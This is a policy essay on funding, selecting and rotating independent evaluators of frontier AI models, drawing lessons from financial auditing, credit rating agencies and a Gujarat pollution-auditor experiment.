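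Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that rents its computers may record little capital spending, while a cloud company that builds data centres for other firms records a lot. A charge on everything a developer spends on AI computing, whether it owns or rents the machines, would be harder to avoid.

Paying into the fund wouldn't oblige a developer to give the fund's evaluators access to its unreleased models, so the same law or agreement would need to require that too.

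### Government and philanthropic money

Government money suits work that benefits everyone and that no company can profit from fully. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, apply this argument to benchmarks. In their model, a private producer receives only a share, α, of the value that a good benchmark creates for society. It therefore stops investing when

α × (social value of another dollar of investment) = cost of that dollar,

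although society would benefit from further investment until the full value equalled the cost.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose that spending *I* million dollars on a benchmark creates 20√*I* million dollars of social value. Spending $100 million would be best for society, but a producer that keeps 30% of the value would maximize its profit by spending only $9 million. Esposito and Zhang add that good benchmarks become more expensive as AI improves, because only scarce experts can write questions that still distinguish between the best models. They favour sustained public or quasi-public funding.

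Governments can pay for evaluations without having public employees do all the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four arrangements for creating them. Government institutes can write evaluations alone, write them with contractors, or fund outsiders to write them independently, or developers can write their own. The researchers first ask who has the skills, secret information, money and access to models that the work needs. Among those who do, they then ask who would be quick and independent enough, and whether a government could tell if the evaluation didn't work.

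In one example, they assign government the job of testing whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the test may need classified information and deep access to the model. Studying whether a model helps people use unclassified biological information takes expertise but little secrecy, so they recommend that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps require developers to produce evaluations that others can verify. They recommend the same for testing whether people could misuse a model for cyberattacks, if the testers need only ordinary access.

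The criteria draw on work by Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024), who examined nine auditing regimes in other industries. Public bodies, or private bodies they appointed, tended to have a larger role where the risks were high and the information sensitive. Stein and colleagues also warned that too much public involvement could make evaluation less efficient. Their comparison shows what other industries do, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of how well the arrangements work.

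Governments have conflicts of interest too, since a government that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome a report that delays its best company. Thurnherr and colleagues also worry that a government institute could become a single point of failure if it lost its budget, and they want independent evaluators with varied sources of income. In the next few years, governments could give such evaluators quick grants, computing power and protection from legal liability, and could help them by negotiating access to models.

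Philanthropy can move faster than government and support work that neither developers nor officials want. It has paid for much of the field so far, including most of METR's work, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and insufficient. Donors may also own shares in developers. No study has measured whether this affects AI evaluations, but there is related evidence from Moody's, whose two largest shareholders owned about 23.5% of it between 2001 and 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave better ratings, relative to S&P, to companies in which those shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. Donors don't own evaluators, but an evaluator that depends on one donor may face similar pressure.

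### When the developer should pay

Having the developer pay the evaluator directly has advantages. The developer knows when a model will be ready and can hire an evaluator at once. The PCAOB began planning its 2026 budget with the SEC in March 2025 and got final approval the following January. An AI fund that took ten months to approve each test would miss many releases, so it would need a reserve it could spend at short notice. Developers can also afford large, repeated tests that would use up most charitable grants.

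Direct payment also has a moral justification. Thurnherr and colleagues note that developers stand to gain most from advanced AI, so arguably they should bear most of the cost of evaluating it. Otherwise taxpayers and donors subsidise the testing of a commercial product. But a levy also makes developers pay, so this argument supports direct payment only where no levy exists. The lasting advantages of direct payment over a levy are speed and simplicity.

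A client can reduce the conflict by fixing the fee in advance and paying it whatever the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the rating agency loses its whole fee if it proposes a bad rating. A guaranteed fee removes that loss, although the evaluator may still worry about the next contract. A multi-year contract that the developer can't cancel over a finding would only postpone that worry.

A cap on each client's share of income would also help. US rules bar a rating agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its yearly net revenue. In March 2026 the SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption after one client requested an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). An evaluator funded only by equal fees from its clients would need at least 11 of them to obey this rule, and there aren't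 that many frontier developers. But an evaluator could meet the limit if five developers each provided 9% of its income and the other 55% came from grants, a levy or unrelated customers.

Direct payment is safest when the evaluator has little room for judgement and someone else can repeat the test cheaply, and most dangerous when the public can't see the evidence and a false reassurance could lead to deaths.

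| Kind of evaluation | Best payer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine test with published methods and fixed scoring | Developer | The developer pays a fixed fee in advance, and another evaluator can repeat the test. |
| Comparison of models for a particular business use | Users, such as buyers or an industry association | They pay before they choose a model, and no payer sees or influences the draft. |
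| Review of a developer's risk report, or a judgement on whether a model is safe to release | Compulsory levy | Until a levy exists, use grants from several donors, or a developer's fee that makes up a small part of the evaluator's income. |
| Test that needs classified information | Government | Legislators or an independent inspector can see the findings. |
| New test methods and public benchmarks | Government and philanthropy | Several groups receive money, so that one mistake or one donor's outlook doesn't shape the whole field. |
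| Second opinion on an evaluation that the developer paid for | Philanthropy or users | The payer has no large stake in the developer or its competitors. |
| Oversight of the evaluators themselves | Compulsory levy | Neither developers nor evaluators can withhold the money, and the law protects the budget from sudden cuts. |

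## Deciding who picks the evaluator

A guaranteed fee protects an evaluator's income from the current job, but a developer that dislikes the report can still hire someone else next time. Suppose an evaluation pays $2 million. The developer rehires the evaluator 90% of the time after a lenient report and 40% of the time after a strict one. The evaluator's expected income from the next evaluation is then:

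- 0.9 × $2 million = $1.8 million after a lenient report
- 0.4 × $2 million = $0.8 million after a strict report

A strict report costs the evaluator $1 million in expected future fees, even though it is paid in full for the report itself. The loss is far larger if the same odds apply to every contract. An evaluator that is always lenient can expect nine more contracts, worth $18 million, before the developer drops it. One that is always strict can expect two-thirds of a contract, worth about $1.3 million.

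Assigning evaluators removes this cost. If an administrator draws lots among four evaluators, each has a 25% chance of the next job, worth $500,000, whatever it reported last time. The evaluators needn't earn less overall, because each can also be drawn for other developers. A published rota would work as well as a lottery if an evaluator's findings can't change its place in the queue. But if the developer may reject the administrator's choice without giving a reason, it can reject an evaluator that was strict last time, and that evaluator again loses $500,000 for being strict.

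### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that assignment changes what evaluators report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

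Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

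1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit. Plants under the old system paid about $480 on average.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
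4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in smoke, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

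The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the system worked without replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator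 was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from assignment. Every plant in the new system got every part of it, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or accept a bribe from the plant. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of measuring would still have a reason to skip the measurements.

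The experiment also provides some separate evidence on pay for accuracy. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after falling throughout the previous year. But the researchers introduced it at all the treated plants at the same time, so another change at that time might explain the jump. Anyone who copies the experiment should therefore copy the whole package. A developer that lets someone else draw the evaluator's name, but leaves the fee too low and the work unchecked, can't expect the same result.

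The main obstacle to applying the result to AI is that pollution is easier to measure than a model's safety. A college could test the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later. A second team can repeat a fixed test of an AI model in much the same way, but it can't as easily determine whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

### How the United States nearly assigned rating agencies

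In May 2010 the US Senate voted to take the choice of rating agency away from the issuers of structured securities, such as those built from mortgages. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a board would have assigned an agency to give each new security its first rating. *Is Credit Rating Agency Reform Being Lost in the SEC Shuffle?*, in *The Nation*, describes the board as a nonprofit. Agencies with more accurate ratings would reportedly have received more work.

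The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the amendment with a study. The SEC had to examine whether an assignment system was feasible and then set one up as far as it judged necessary or appropriate. When the SEC asked for comments in 2011, it explained that it had to use the Senate's design unless it decided that an alternative "would better serve the public interest and the protection of investors".

The SEC's staff delivered their report in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it compared three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on sharing data with other rating agencies, and new ways of paying for accurate ratings. The staff doubted that assignment would cure the conflict of interest, because an issuer could still pay other agencies for additional ratings and shop among those. Some agencies might also refuse to take part. The staff recommended a public discussion.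 *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2012) described this as a call for more research before any decision.

The SEC held the discussion on May 14, 2013, with one panel on each kind of reform, according to its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the existing system "fatally flawed" and wanted an independent assignment system "without delay". No rule followed, and the law firm Chapman's history of the proposal, *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, ends with the roundtable.

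The law made it easy to stop there, because Congress had told the SEC to create a system but set no deadline and let the SEC decide how much was necessary. The staff's doubts then gave the SEC a reason to wait. By 2013 the market for the worst mortgage securities had also largely disappeared, which made the problem less urgent. A legislature that wants AI evaluators to be assigned should put the system and its starting date in the law, because a regulator choosing between an untested system and further study will be tempted to keep studying.

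### Objections to assignment

Opponents argue that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work has little reason to improve. That is true of a simple lottery, in which the best agency gets as many jobs as the worst. But issuers weren't rewarding accuracy either, as CDO ratings show. An administrator can reward accurate evaluators with more work or, as in Gujarat, more pay.

Deciding who was accurate is harder. Gujarat's auditors could be scored within weeks, whereas a bond may take years to default and events may never test an AI evaluator's warning. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* also asked whether using an official measure of accuracy would interfere with the agencies' methods. An agency that knew how the board scored ratings might copy the assumptions behind the score. If several agencies did so, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a second opinion would be less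 useful.

A lottery could also pick someone who can't do the work, so it should draw only from qualified evaluators. Because Gujarat's auditors held official certificates when they were inventing readings, a list of AI evaluators should depend on samples of each evaluator's past work as well as credentials. An evaluator should qualify only for the kinds of test it has shown it can do.

Another worry is that investors may treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement and do less checking of their own. Too much trust in AAA ratings made the financial crisis worse. But issuers had picked and paid the agencies that gave those ratings, so leaving the choice to issuers doesn't prevent over-reliance. If assigned ratings were more accurate, some of the extra trust would be deserved.

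This danger may be greater in AI, where most people can't assess a technical report. They might hear that a government board chose the evaluator and conclude that the government had approved the model. Putting the administrator outside government would help, and so would a short public statement of what the evaluator did not test. Neither would fully solve the problem, because companies will probably mention the assignment in their marketing more often than its limits.

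The staff's concern about additional ratings also applies to AI. A developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator's report could pay another organisation for a friendlier one. This would do less harm than ordinary shopping as long as both reports are public, because readers would have at least one report from an evaluator the developer didn't choose. The harm would be greater if the developer could keep the assigned report secret.

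An assignment board can have its own conflicts of interest, a problem the SEC's agenda also raised. Investors on a board might own the securities that need rating. In AI, a board of experienced evaluators would divide work among its members' friends, former colleagues and competitors.

### Opening the data to agencies nobody hired

The SEC had already tried a milder remedy, which left the issuer's choice alone but gave other agencies the information they needed to publish rival ratings. It adopted the rule in 2009, and agencies had to comply from June 2010. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) describe how it works:

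1. An agency hired to rate a structured security lists the deal on a password-protected website.
2. The issuer or its bank posts everything it gives the hired agency on another website, at the same time.
3. Any other registered agency can see this information free of charge after giving the SEC a written certification.

The certification allows the agency to use the data only to produce or monitor ratings, as an SEC filing on the rule explains. The agency must also meet what the financial software company DFIN (2023) calls the "10 times/10% test". In essence, an agency that looks at ten or more securities in a year must rate at least a tenth of them, which stops agencies from collecting their competitors' data without doing any rating.

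Few agencies seem to have used the rule to challenge a hired agency. In 2018 a trade group for the American securitisation industry, writing jointly with its Australian counterpart, told the SEC that very few unhired agencies had asked for access, based on discussions among the issuers it represented. Those issuers have a reason to call the rule useless, because they have to maintain the websites, but they would also know who had asked for a password. The SEC did not endorse the claim, but it told its staff to study the rule's effectiveness further.

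The rule may have had other benefits. Kevin Duignan, an executive at Fitch, said it had ended unequal access to information among agencies, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics*. That would make it harder for bankers to play agencies off against each other. Private Banker International's summary of the SEC's 2013 annual report noted that agencies were also publishing commentary on ratings they hadn't been hired to give. Commentary can warn investors, but it costs much less to produce than a full rating and commits the agency to less.

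Agencies probably didn't do more because nobody had hired them, so nobody would pay for the work. A full rating takes skilled analysts' time, and the rule gave agencies data but not a paying customer, which they mainly lacked.

AI evaluators are often in the opposite position. Some have grants to pay for their work but can't get access to unreleased models. Giving every approved evaluator the same access as the one the developer hired might therefore achieve more in AI than it did in finance. Such a rule would need a cap on the number of evaluators, since each additional one could leak information, and a fund for those without grants. The developer could still choose the main evaluator, so the rule would at best supplement assignment.

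### A design for AI evaluators

The most detailed proposal for assigning AI evaluators is the November 2026 design by Kalkar and colleagues. It applies to independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that recent US laws and bills would license or designate to assess AI systems. One body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and review the quality of their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect money from companies, then choose and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor IVOs could help govern the administrator.

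An evaluation would go through these stages:

1. The administrator invites bids. Companies may give technical advice on what the work requires, but they have no vote on who gets it.
2. Each interested IVO bids by submitting an evaluation plan. The plan names the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it may affect, the methods and the evidence the IVO needs.
3. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms and must disclose conflicts of interest, first checks the plans for quality, security and expertise. It compares prices only among those that pass.
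4. If several bidders qualify, the committee chooses by open rotation or competition, without favouring the incumbent or simply taking the cheapest.
5. The company may object if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. It can't ask for the evaluator most likely to reach a favourable conclusion.
6. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the IVO finishes collecting data, delivers its evidence and submits the final assessment. Payment depends on using certified staff and following the plan, with any changes explained.

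An evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A bonus for each fault would encourage evaluators to report trivial ones. The administrator would know only that the evaluator had completed each stage, not what it found, so it couldn't easily reward evaluators whose conclusions it liked.

Including the test plan in the bid also commits evaluators to their tests before anyone sees a result. They may still explore something unexpected, but their report has to separate that work from the planned tests.

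The design leaves the committee with more discretion than the researchers had in Gujarat. Judging plans should select better evaluators than a lottery would, but an IVO that wants to win future bids may choose methods to please the committee, and a committee that depends on political support may prefer evaluators who avoid controversy. The administrator could reduce these risks by having the committee decide only which bids are good enough, then drawing lots among them. If the fund paid part of the cost of bidding, small evaluators would also lose less on unsuccessful bids.

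Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions in the design don't exist yet. Nobody has tested the design as a whole, and their case for it rests on comparisons with other industries. It also needs a law requiring companies to pay and to accept the administrator's choice of evaluator.

### Few evaluators and little time

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted assigned work than the experiment could use. The pool of frontier AI evaluators is far smaller, and Kalkar and colleagues say it overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and the evaluators developers already employ. After an administrator excludes those with conflicts, only one candidate may remain for a lottery.

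Assignment can still help when only one evaluator is qualified, because its main benefit is that an evaluator's next job doesn't depend on its findings. If an administrator holds the contract and promises the only qualified evaluator the next three assessments, the developer can't punish a strict report by cancelling them. But an evaluator without competitors could charge too much or become careless. The administrator would need to fix the price in advance, as in the Gujarat experiment, and spend some of its money on training a second team.

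Evaluators should be listed separately by specialty, so that an organisation that tests for biological risks isn't drawn to assess a cyberattack tool. An expert on deception may know little about either. Where no single organisation can do the whole job, Kalkar and colleagues would let several work together, with one accountable for the result. This may also be the easiest way to bring new evaluators into the field, since a small team could take on one part of an assessment before leading one.

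Secrecy is a reason to approve evaluators before the draw. A developer can reasonably refuse to show an unreleased model to an organisation that can't protect it. But if the developer checks an evaluator's security only after the draw, it can use the check to reject an evaluator it dislikes. In Kalkar and colleagues' design, the body that approves IVOs, or a contractor it trusts, checks their security. An evaluator that mishandles confidential information could lose its status and face legal action.

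The release schedule is the hardest condition to meet. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If choosing an evaluator took six weeks and testing took three, the next model could be out before the evaluator had finished testing the last one. Separate bidding for every release would delay either the models or the evaluations, and developers would press to delay the evaluations.

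An administrator could instead assign an evaluator to a developer for a fixed period that covers several releases. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they do in finance. A longer assignment lets the evaluator learn the developer's systems, but the evaluator might also become too friendly with the developer's staff.

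When an administrator assigns evaluators, an evaluator's next contract doesn't depend on pleasing the developer, but assignment doesn't remove other ties between them, such as free model credits. The administrator should therefore pay for any credits the assessment needs and exclude evaluators that depend heavily on the developer for other work.

### The developers' case for choosing

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers, argues in a report on third-party assessments that developers are in the best position to choose their evaluators. It cites the shortage of rigorous, secure evaluators and the lack of technical standards. For these reasons, it says, developers bring in evaluators "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", taking into account the model, its intended use, the risk and the evaluator's qualifications.

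This argument has some merit. A developer knows when a model is stable enough to test, which safeguards are new and where its staff lack expertise. An administrator without that knowledge could send the wrong specialist or send the right one too early. The forum also notes that reviews of a developer's testing methods are most useful while the developer can still change them, which favours early, informal help.

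But these arguments only support giving the developer a say in the timing and the skills required, not letting it pick the evaluator. A hospital can tell a regulator that it needs an inspector who understands radiology without naming the inspector. The shortage of secure evaluators likewise justifies a published security standard, which an independent body can apply to every evaluator.

The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes between purposes of outside work, and these offer a sensible way to divide the choice.

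| Purpose of the work | Who should pick | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding expertise or staff to the developer's own testing | Developer | The work helps the developer and doesn't check its public claims. The developer should describe it as part of its own testing. |
| Reviewing the developer's methods before it uses them | Developer | Early advice is useful, but the adviser shouldn't later judge the finished assessment. |
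| Confirming the developer's results and conclusions | Independent administrator | Outsiders rely on the answer, and the developer gains from a favourable one. |
| Testing safety claims by different methods | Independent administrator | The choice of method can change the result, so the developer shouldn't choose who makes it. |
| Testing that needs classified information | Government | Only people with security clearance can do the work. |

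The forum does not propose this division, and some developers would probably resist it. Under it, they could keep most of their current arrangements with specialists but could not present those arrangements as independent confirmation.

### Assigning evaluators without a law

A developer that wants a credible assessment doesn't need to wait for legislation. It could ask a university, an insurer or a charitable fund to act as administrator, provided that the organisation has no large stake in the developer or its competitors. A simple version would work like this:

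1. The administrator publishes the skills and security each kind of test requires, and lists the evaluators that meet them.
2. It removes evaluators with serious conflicts and draws one name and a reserve for each kind of test. The assignment covers every major release for a fixed period.
3. The developer has a few days to object, with documents, to a conflict or a missing qualification. The administrator decides.
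4. The administrator announces the assignment before testing starts. If it later replaces the evaluator, it announces that too and gives the reason.
5. The developer pays the full cost into an account that only the administrator can spend, and the administrator keeps some of the money for back-checks.

Drawing the names before a release protects the schedule, and having a reserve means the developer doesn't get to choose a replacement if one evaluator has a conflict or falls ill. The announcement makes it harder for the developer to drop an evaluator quietly after seeing a draft. The developer could still abandon the scheme or refuse access to its next model, because it has only made a promise. But if it withdrew after a strict report, it would have to do so publicly, whereas today it can just not call the evaluator again.

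## Limiting how long an evaluator serves

An administrator that assigns an evaluator to a developer for several releases has to decide when the assignment should end. Auditing has two kinds of term limit. Partner rotation replaces the person who leads the audit but keeps the same firm, while firm rotation replaces the firm.

Partner rotation mainly addresses familiarity. A partner who has worked with the same managers for years may trust them too readily or hesitate to question a method he or she approved earlier. Firm rotation also addresses the firm's strong financial incentive to avoid upsetting a client it hopes to keep for decades, which remains when only the lead partner changes.

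Replacing either the audit partner or the whole firm loses knowledge of the client. The loss is smaller when only the partner changes, because the new partner works with the same colleagues, files and methods. A new firm may also bid low to win the client, which leaves it short of money for the audit when it has the most to learn.

### The rules for auditors and rating agencies

The American accounting profession introduced partner rotation in the 1970s. Lead partners generally had to leave a client's audit after seven years and could return two years later. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act cut the limit to five years, and the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003) extended rotation to other partners on the audit. Under SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC (2003), a lead partner who moves to another audit firm and keeps the same client may serve only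 the rest of the five years.

A European Union regulation that took effect in 2016 limits both partners and firms.

| Who must rotate | Longest service | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| US lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| Certain other US audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU lead audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audit firms | 10 years, with extensions | 4 years |

EU countries may let an audit firm stay for up to 20 years if the company it audits invites competing bids after the first ten, or up to 24 if the company then appoints a second auditor to share the work. In exceptional cases, a regulator can add two more years. Accountancy Europe (2022) counted 18 European countries that allowed an extension after competitive bidding, 15 of them for the full ten years. In those 15, the ten-year limit requires a company to reconsider its auditor but not to replace it,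 because the old firm can bid again and win.

The United States never required companies to rotate audit firms. After heavy lobbying by accountants, the reforms that followed Enron required only individual auditors to rotate, according to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011). The PCAOB later revived the idea of firm rotation but dropped it in early 2014 under political pressure, after a vote against it in Congress in July 2013. This history shows that firm rotation was unpopular, but not whether it works.

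The EU also requires some rating agencies to rotate. Since 2013, an agency hired to rate re-securitisations (securities built from other securitised debts) may rate new ones containing assets from the same originator for at most four years. The limit does not apply if at least four agencies each rate more than 10% of the outstanding deals, according to a European Parliament summary. This exception gives issuers a reason to spread their business among agencies, which might achieve more than forcing them to switch. But the rule covers only a small part of the market, so audits provide much better evidence on rotation.

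### What happens when the partner changes

In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used unusual Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to a company's draft accounts. They found that compulsory partner rotation led to better audits in the years immediately around the change. One likely reason is that a departing partner doesn't want a successor to find mistakes. The successor can also correct the previous partner's errors without having to admit to a mistake of their own.

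American data show much less benefit from rotation. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) covers 3,333 listed clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, including 3,852 changes of lead partner. It compares the same clients at different points in a partner's five-year term, on measures such as accounting adjustments, fraud scores and inspectors' findings. On average, audit quality did not fall as partners stayed longer. The tests were sensitive enough to detect a yearly change in accounting adjustments equal to 0.07% of a company's assets.

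The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which fits the Chinese finding that newcomers catch old errors. The two studies also used different measures. The Chinese study looked at audit adjustments, which reflect the auditor's work, whereas most of the American measures also depend on the client's own accounting.

All these companies already had a five-year limit, so the American result doesn't show that limits are unnecessary. Quality might have fallen in the tenth year if anyone had been allowed to stay that long. Gipper and Leuz held positions at the PCAOB, which supplied the data but did not review their results.

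Changing partners had a modest cost, as audit hours rose in the new partner's first year while fees fell. Both trends later reversed. At larger clients, the next partner seems to have shadowed the old one before taking over.

### What happens when the firm changes

Italy has required audit firm rotation since 1975, with a limit of nine years. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that outgoing auditors worked as hard as usual in their last year but charged 7% more. New auditors charged 16% less than normal and worked 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. They later more than recovered the discount through higher fees. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years, which suggests that new firms took a long time to learn about their clients.

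Another Italian study offers a different explanation for why audits were better in later years. Italian companies appointed their auditors for three years and could reappoint them twice. Zanella reports in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* that Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found audit quality was highest in the third term, when the company could no longer reappoint the firm. They think auditors were more lenient earlier because they wanted to be reappointed.

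Both explanations may be partly right. If auditors improve because they learn, they should stay longer, but if they improve because they can no longer win a renewal, each should serve a single term that the client can't renew.

From 2006 Italy also limited partners to six years, so partner rotation could be compared with firm rotation. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) covers 2006 to 2012. A new partner was associated with a fall of 26% to 36% in the paper's measures of distorted earnings. A new firm brought no further improvement, and investors seemed to find reported earnings less informative after the firm changed.

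This appears to favour partner rotation, but Horton and colleagues point out that it may have been effective in Italy because partners knew a rival firm would eventually see their work. That would explain why partner rotation seemed to achieve more in Italy than in the United States.

Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026), in *Auditor rotation*, conclude from the recent literature that rotating firms has limited or negative effects on audit quality and that rotating partners may be the more balanced choice. They wrote some of the Italian studies themselves. ICAS, a Scottish accountancy body, had earlier reviewed the evidence on firm rotation and found it inconclusive, with some sign that rotation makes auditors look more independent. Overall, the evidence modestly supports changing the lead partner but offers little support for changing the firm.

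### How many evaluators rotation needs

Firm rotation also requires enough firms. Suppose five evaluators are qualified to assess a developer's models, but two have ties to that developer, leaving A, B and C. If A serves first, B and C can serve the next two terms, and then A has to return, so each evaluator can stay away for at most two terms after serving. If C's new director holds shares in the developer, only A and B remain, and each can stay away for just one term.

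A rule that sets the time away in years needs at least this many eligible evaluators:

1 + (years away ÷ years in a term, rounded up)

If evaluators must sit out three years between terms, one-year terms require four evaluators in rotation, while three-year terms require only two. Short terms therefore use up a small field quickly. They also work only if each replacement has staff free when its turn comes, which is doubtful while evaluators are so scarce.

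Two evaluators that take turns may also go easy on each other. Each knows the other will soon review its work, so both gain from overlooking the other's mistakes. CUHK Business School describes a similar worry in China, where close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors have raised doubts about rotation. Adding a third evaluator makes this kind of tacit cooperation harder to maintain.

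If only one qualified evaluator has no ties to the developer, firm rotation would leave the developer with an unqualified evaluator or none at all.

### Terms when a new model appears every two months

If a developer releases a model every two months, an evaluator could assess about 30 releases under a five-year limit and about 60 under a ten-year limit. An auditor with the same limits would sign only five or ten sets of annual accounts.

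Familiarity probably depends more on hours spent together than on years elapsed. In the American data, the median lead partner spent 293 hours a year on a client, or about 1,465 hours over five years. An evaluator embedded with a developer for 40 hours a week would reach that total in 37 weeks. One who leads three weeks of testing for each release would reach it in about two years. The comparison is rough because not all of those hours involve contact with the client's staff, but it suggests that limits copied from auditing would be far too long.

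An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. Reviewing a developer's whole risk report requires knowing how the company makes decisions, which records exist and whom to ask, and learning this probably takes two or three releases. A skilled newcomer with good access can do some other kinds of work almost at once. METR's red-teaming of Anthropic's monitoring system, for example, took only three weeks.

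Much of what an evaluator learns about one model loses its value when the developer releases the next one, so rotating evaluators wastes less product knowledge than rotating auditors does. Knowledge of the developer's staff and procedures stays useful for longer, but the friendships evaluators form while gaining it also last.

### Rotating the lead, the reviewer or the firm

For most AI evaluations, the lead should step down after about two years and then stay away from that developer for another two. An embedded evaluator should move on after about a year. Even a small organisation can manage this if it has two people able to lead. The new lead could shadow the old one for a single release, but a longer handover might pass on the old lead's assumptions along with their knowledge. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) lists shadowing among the practices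 that could prevent a fresh look.

In a team of 20, though, the new lead has probably sat near the old one for years and discussed the same tests. A second reviewer from another evaluator, replaced each year, would bring a more independent view to the test plan, the evidence and the draft report. The job needn't be large. The median reviewing partner in the American study spent 51 hours a year on a client, about a sixth of the lead partner's time. If Italian partners became more careful because of scrutiny from rivals, an outside reviewer would provide that scrutiny without replacing the whole team. The developer would have to give the reviewer access to confidential evidence, so the contract should provide for that from the start.

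Compulsory rotation of the whole evaluating organisation can wait until a speciality has at least three qualified organisations without ties to the developer. Before then, an independent administrator could reopen the assignment every three years and let the current evaluator compete for it. If the developer still chooses its own evaluator, it is safer to limit the evaluator to one three-year term and bar its return until another organisation has served. The Italian evidence suggests that an evaluator with no chance of reappointment will be stricter, and gives no sign that it will stop trying in its final year. Having someone other than the bidders fix the fee in advance would prevent the low opening bids.

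Any change of evaluator needs a handover. The EU requires an outgoing audit firm to give its successor access to certain earlier reports. An outgoing AI evaluator should hand over its test plans, the faults it found and any unresolved disputes with the developer. Otherwise, the developer could wait for a change of evaluator and present an old problem as solved. The outgoing evaluator should also remain banned from selling advice to the developer until it is allowed to return as its evaluator.

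A maximum term does not stop a client from getting rid of a strict evaluator early. Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its partners, off Enron work after he challenged the company's accounting. But early replacement can also be justified. Gipper and colleagues found that unexplained early departures tended to follow faulty accounts and bad inspection results, which suggests that audit firms were replacing some partners for poor work. The administrator should therefore allow early replacements, but require a written reason and speak to the departing evaluator.

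### Moving between evaluator and developer

Rotation does little good if the lead evaluator leaves to work for the developer. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top executives or financial officers worked on its audit for the firm during the year before the current audit began. The SEC extended this ban to other jobs overseeing the company's financial reporting but exempted junior staff who had spent ten hours or less on the audit.

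The penalty falls on the audit firm, which loses the client. In AI, the same rule could reward a developer that disliked a strict evaluator, because the developer could disqualify the whole organisation for a year by hiring one of its staff. With only three eligible evaluators, one such hire would remove a third of them.

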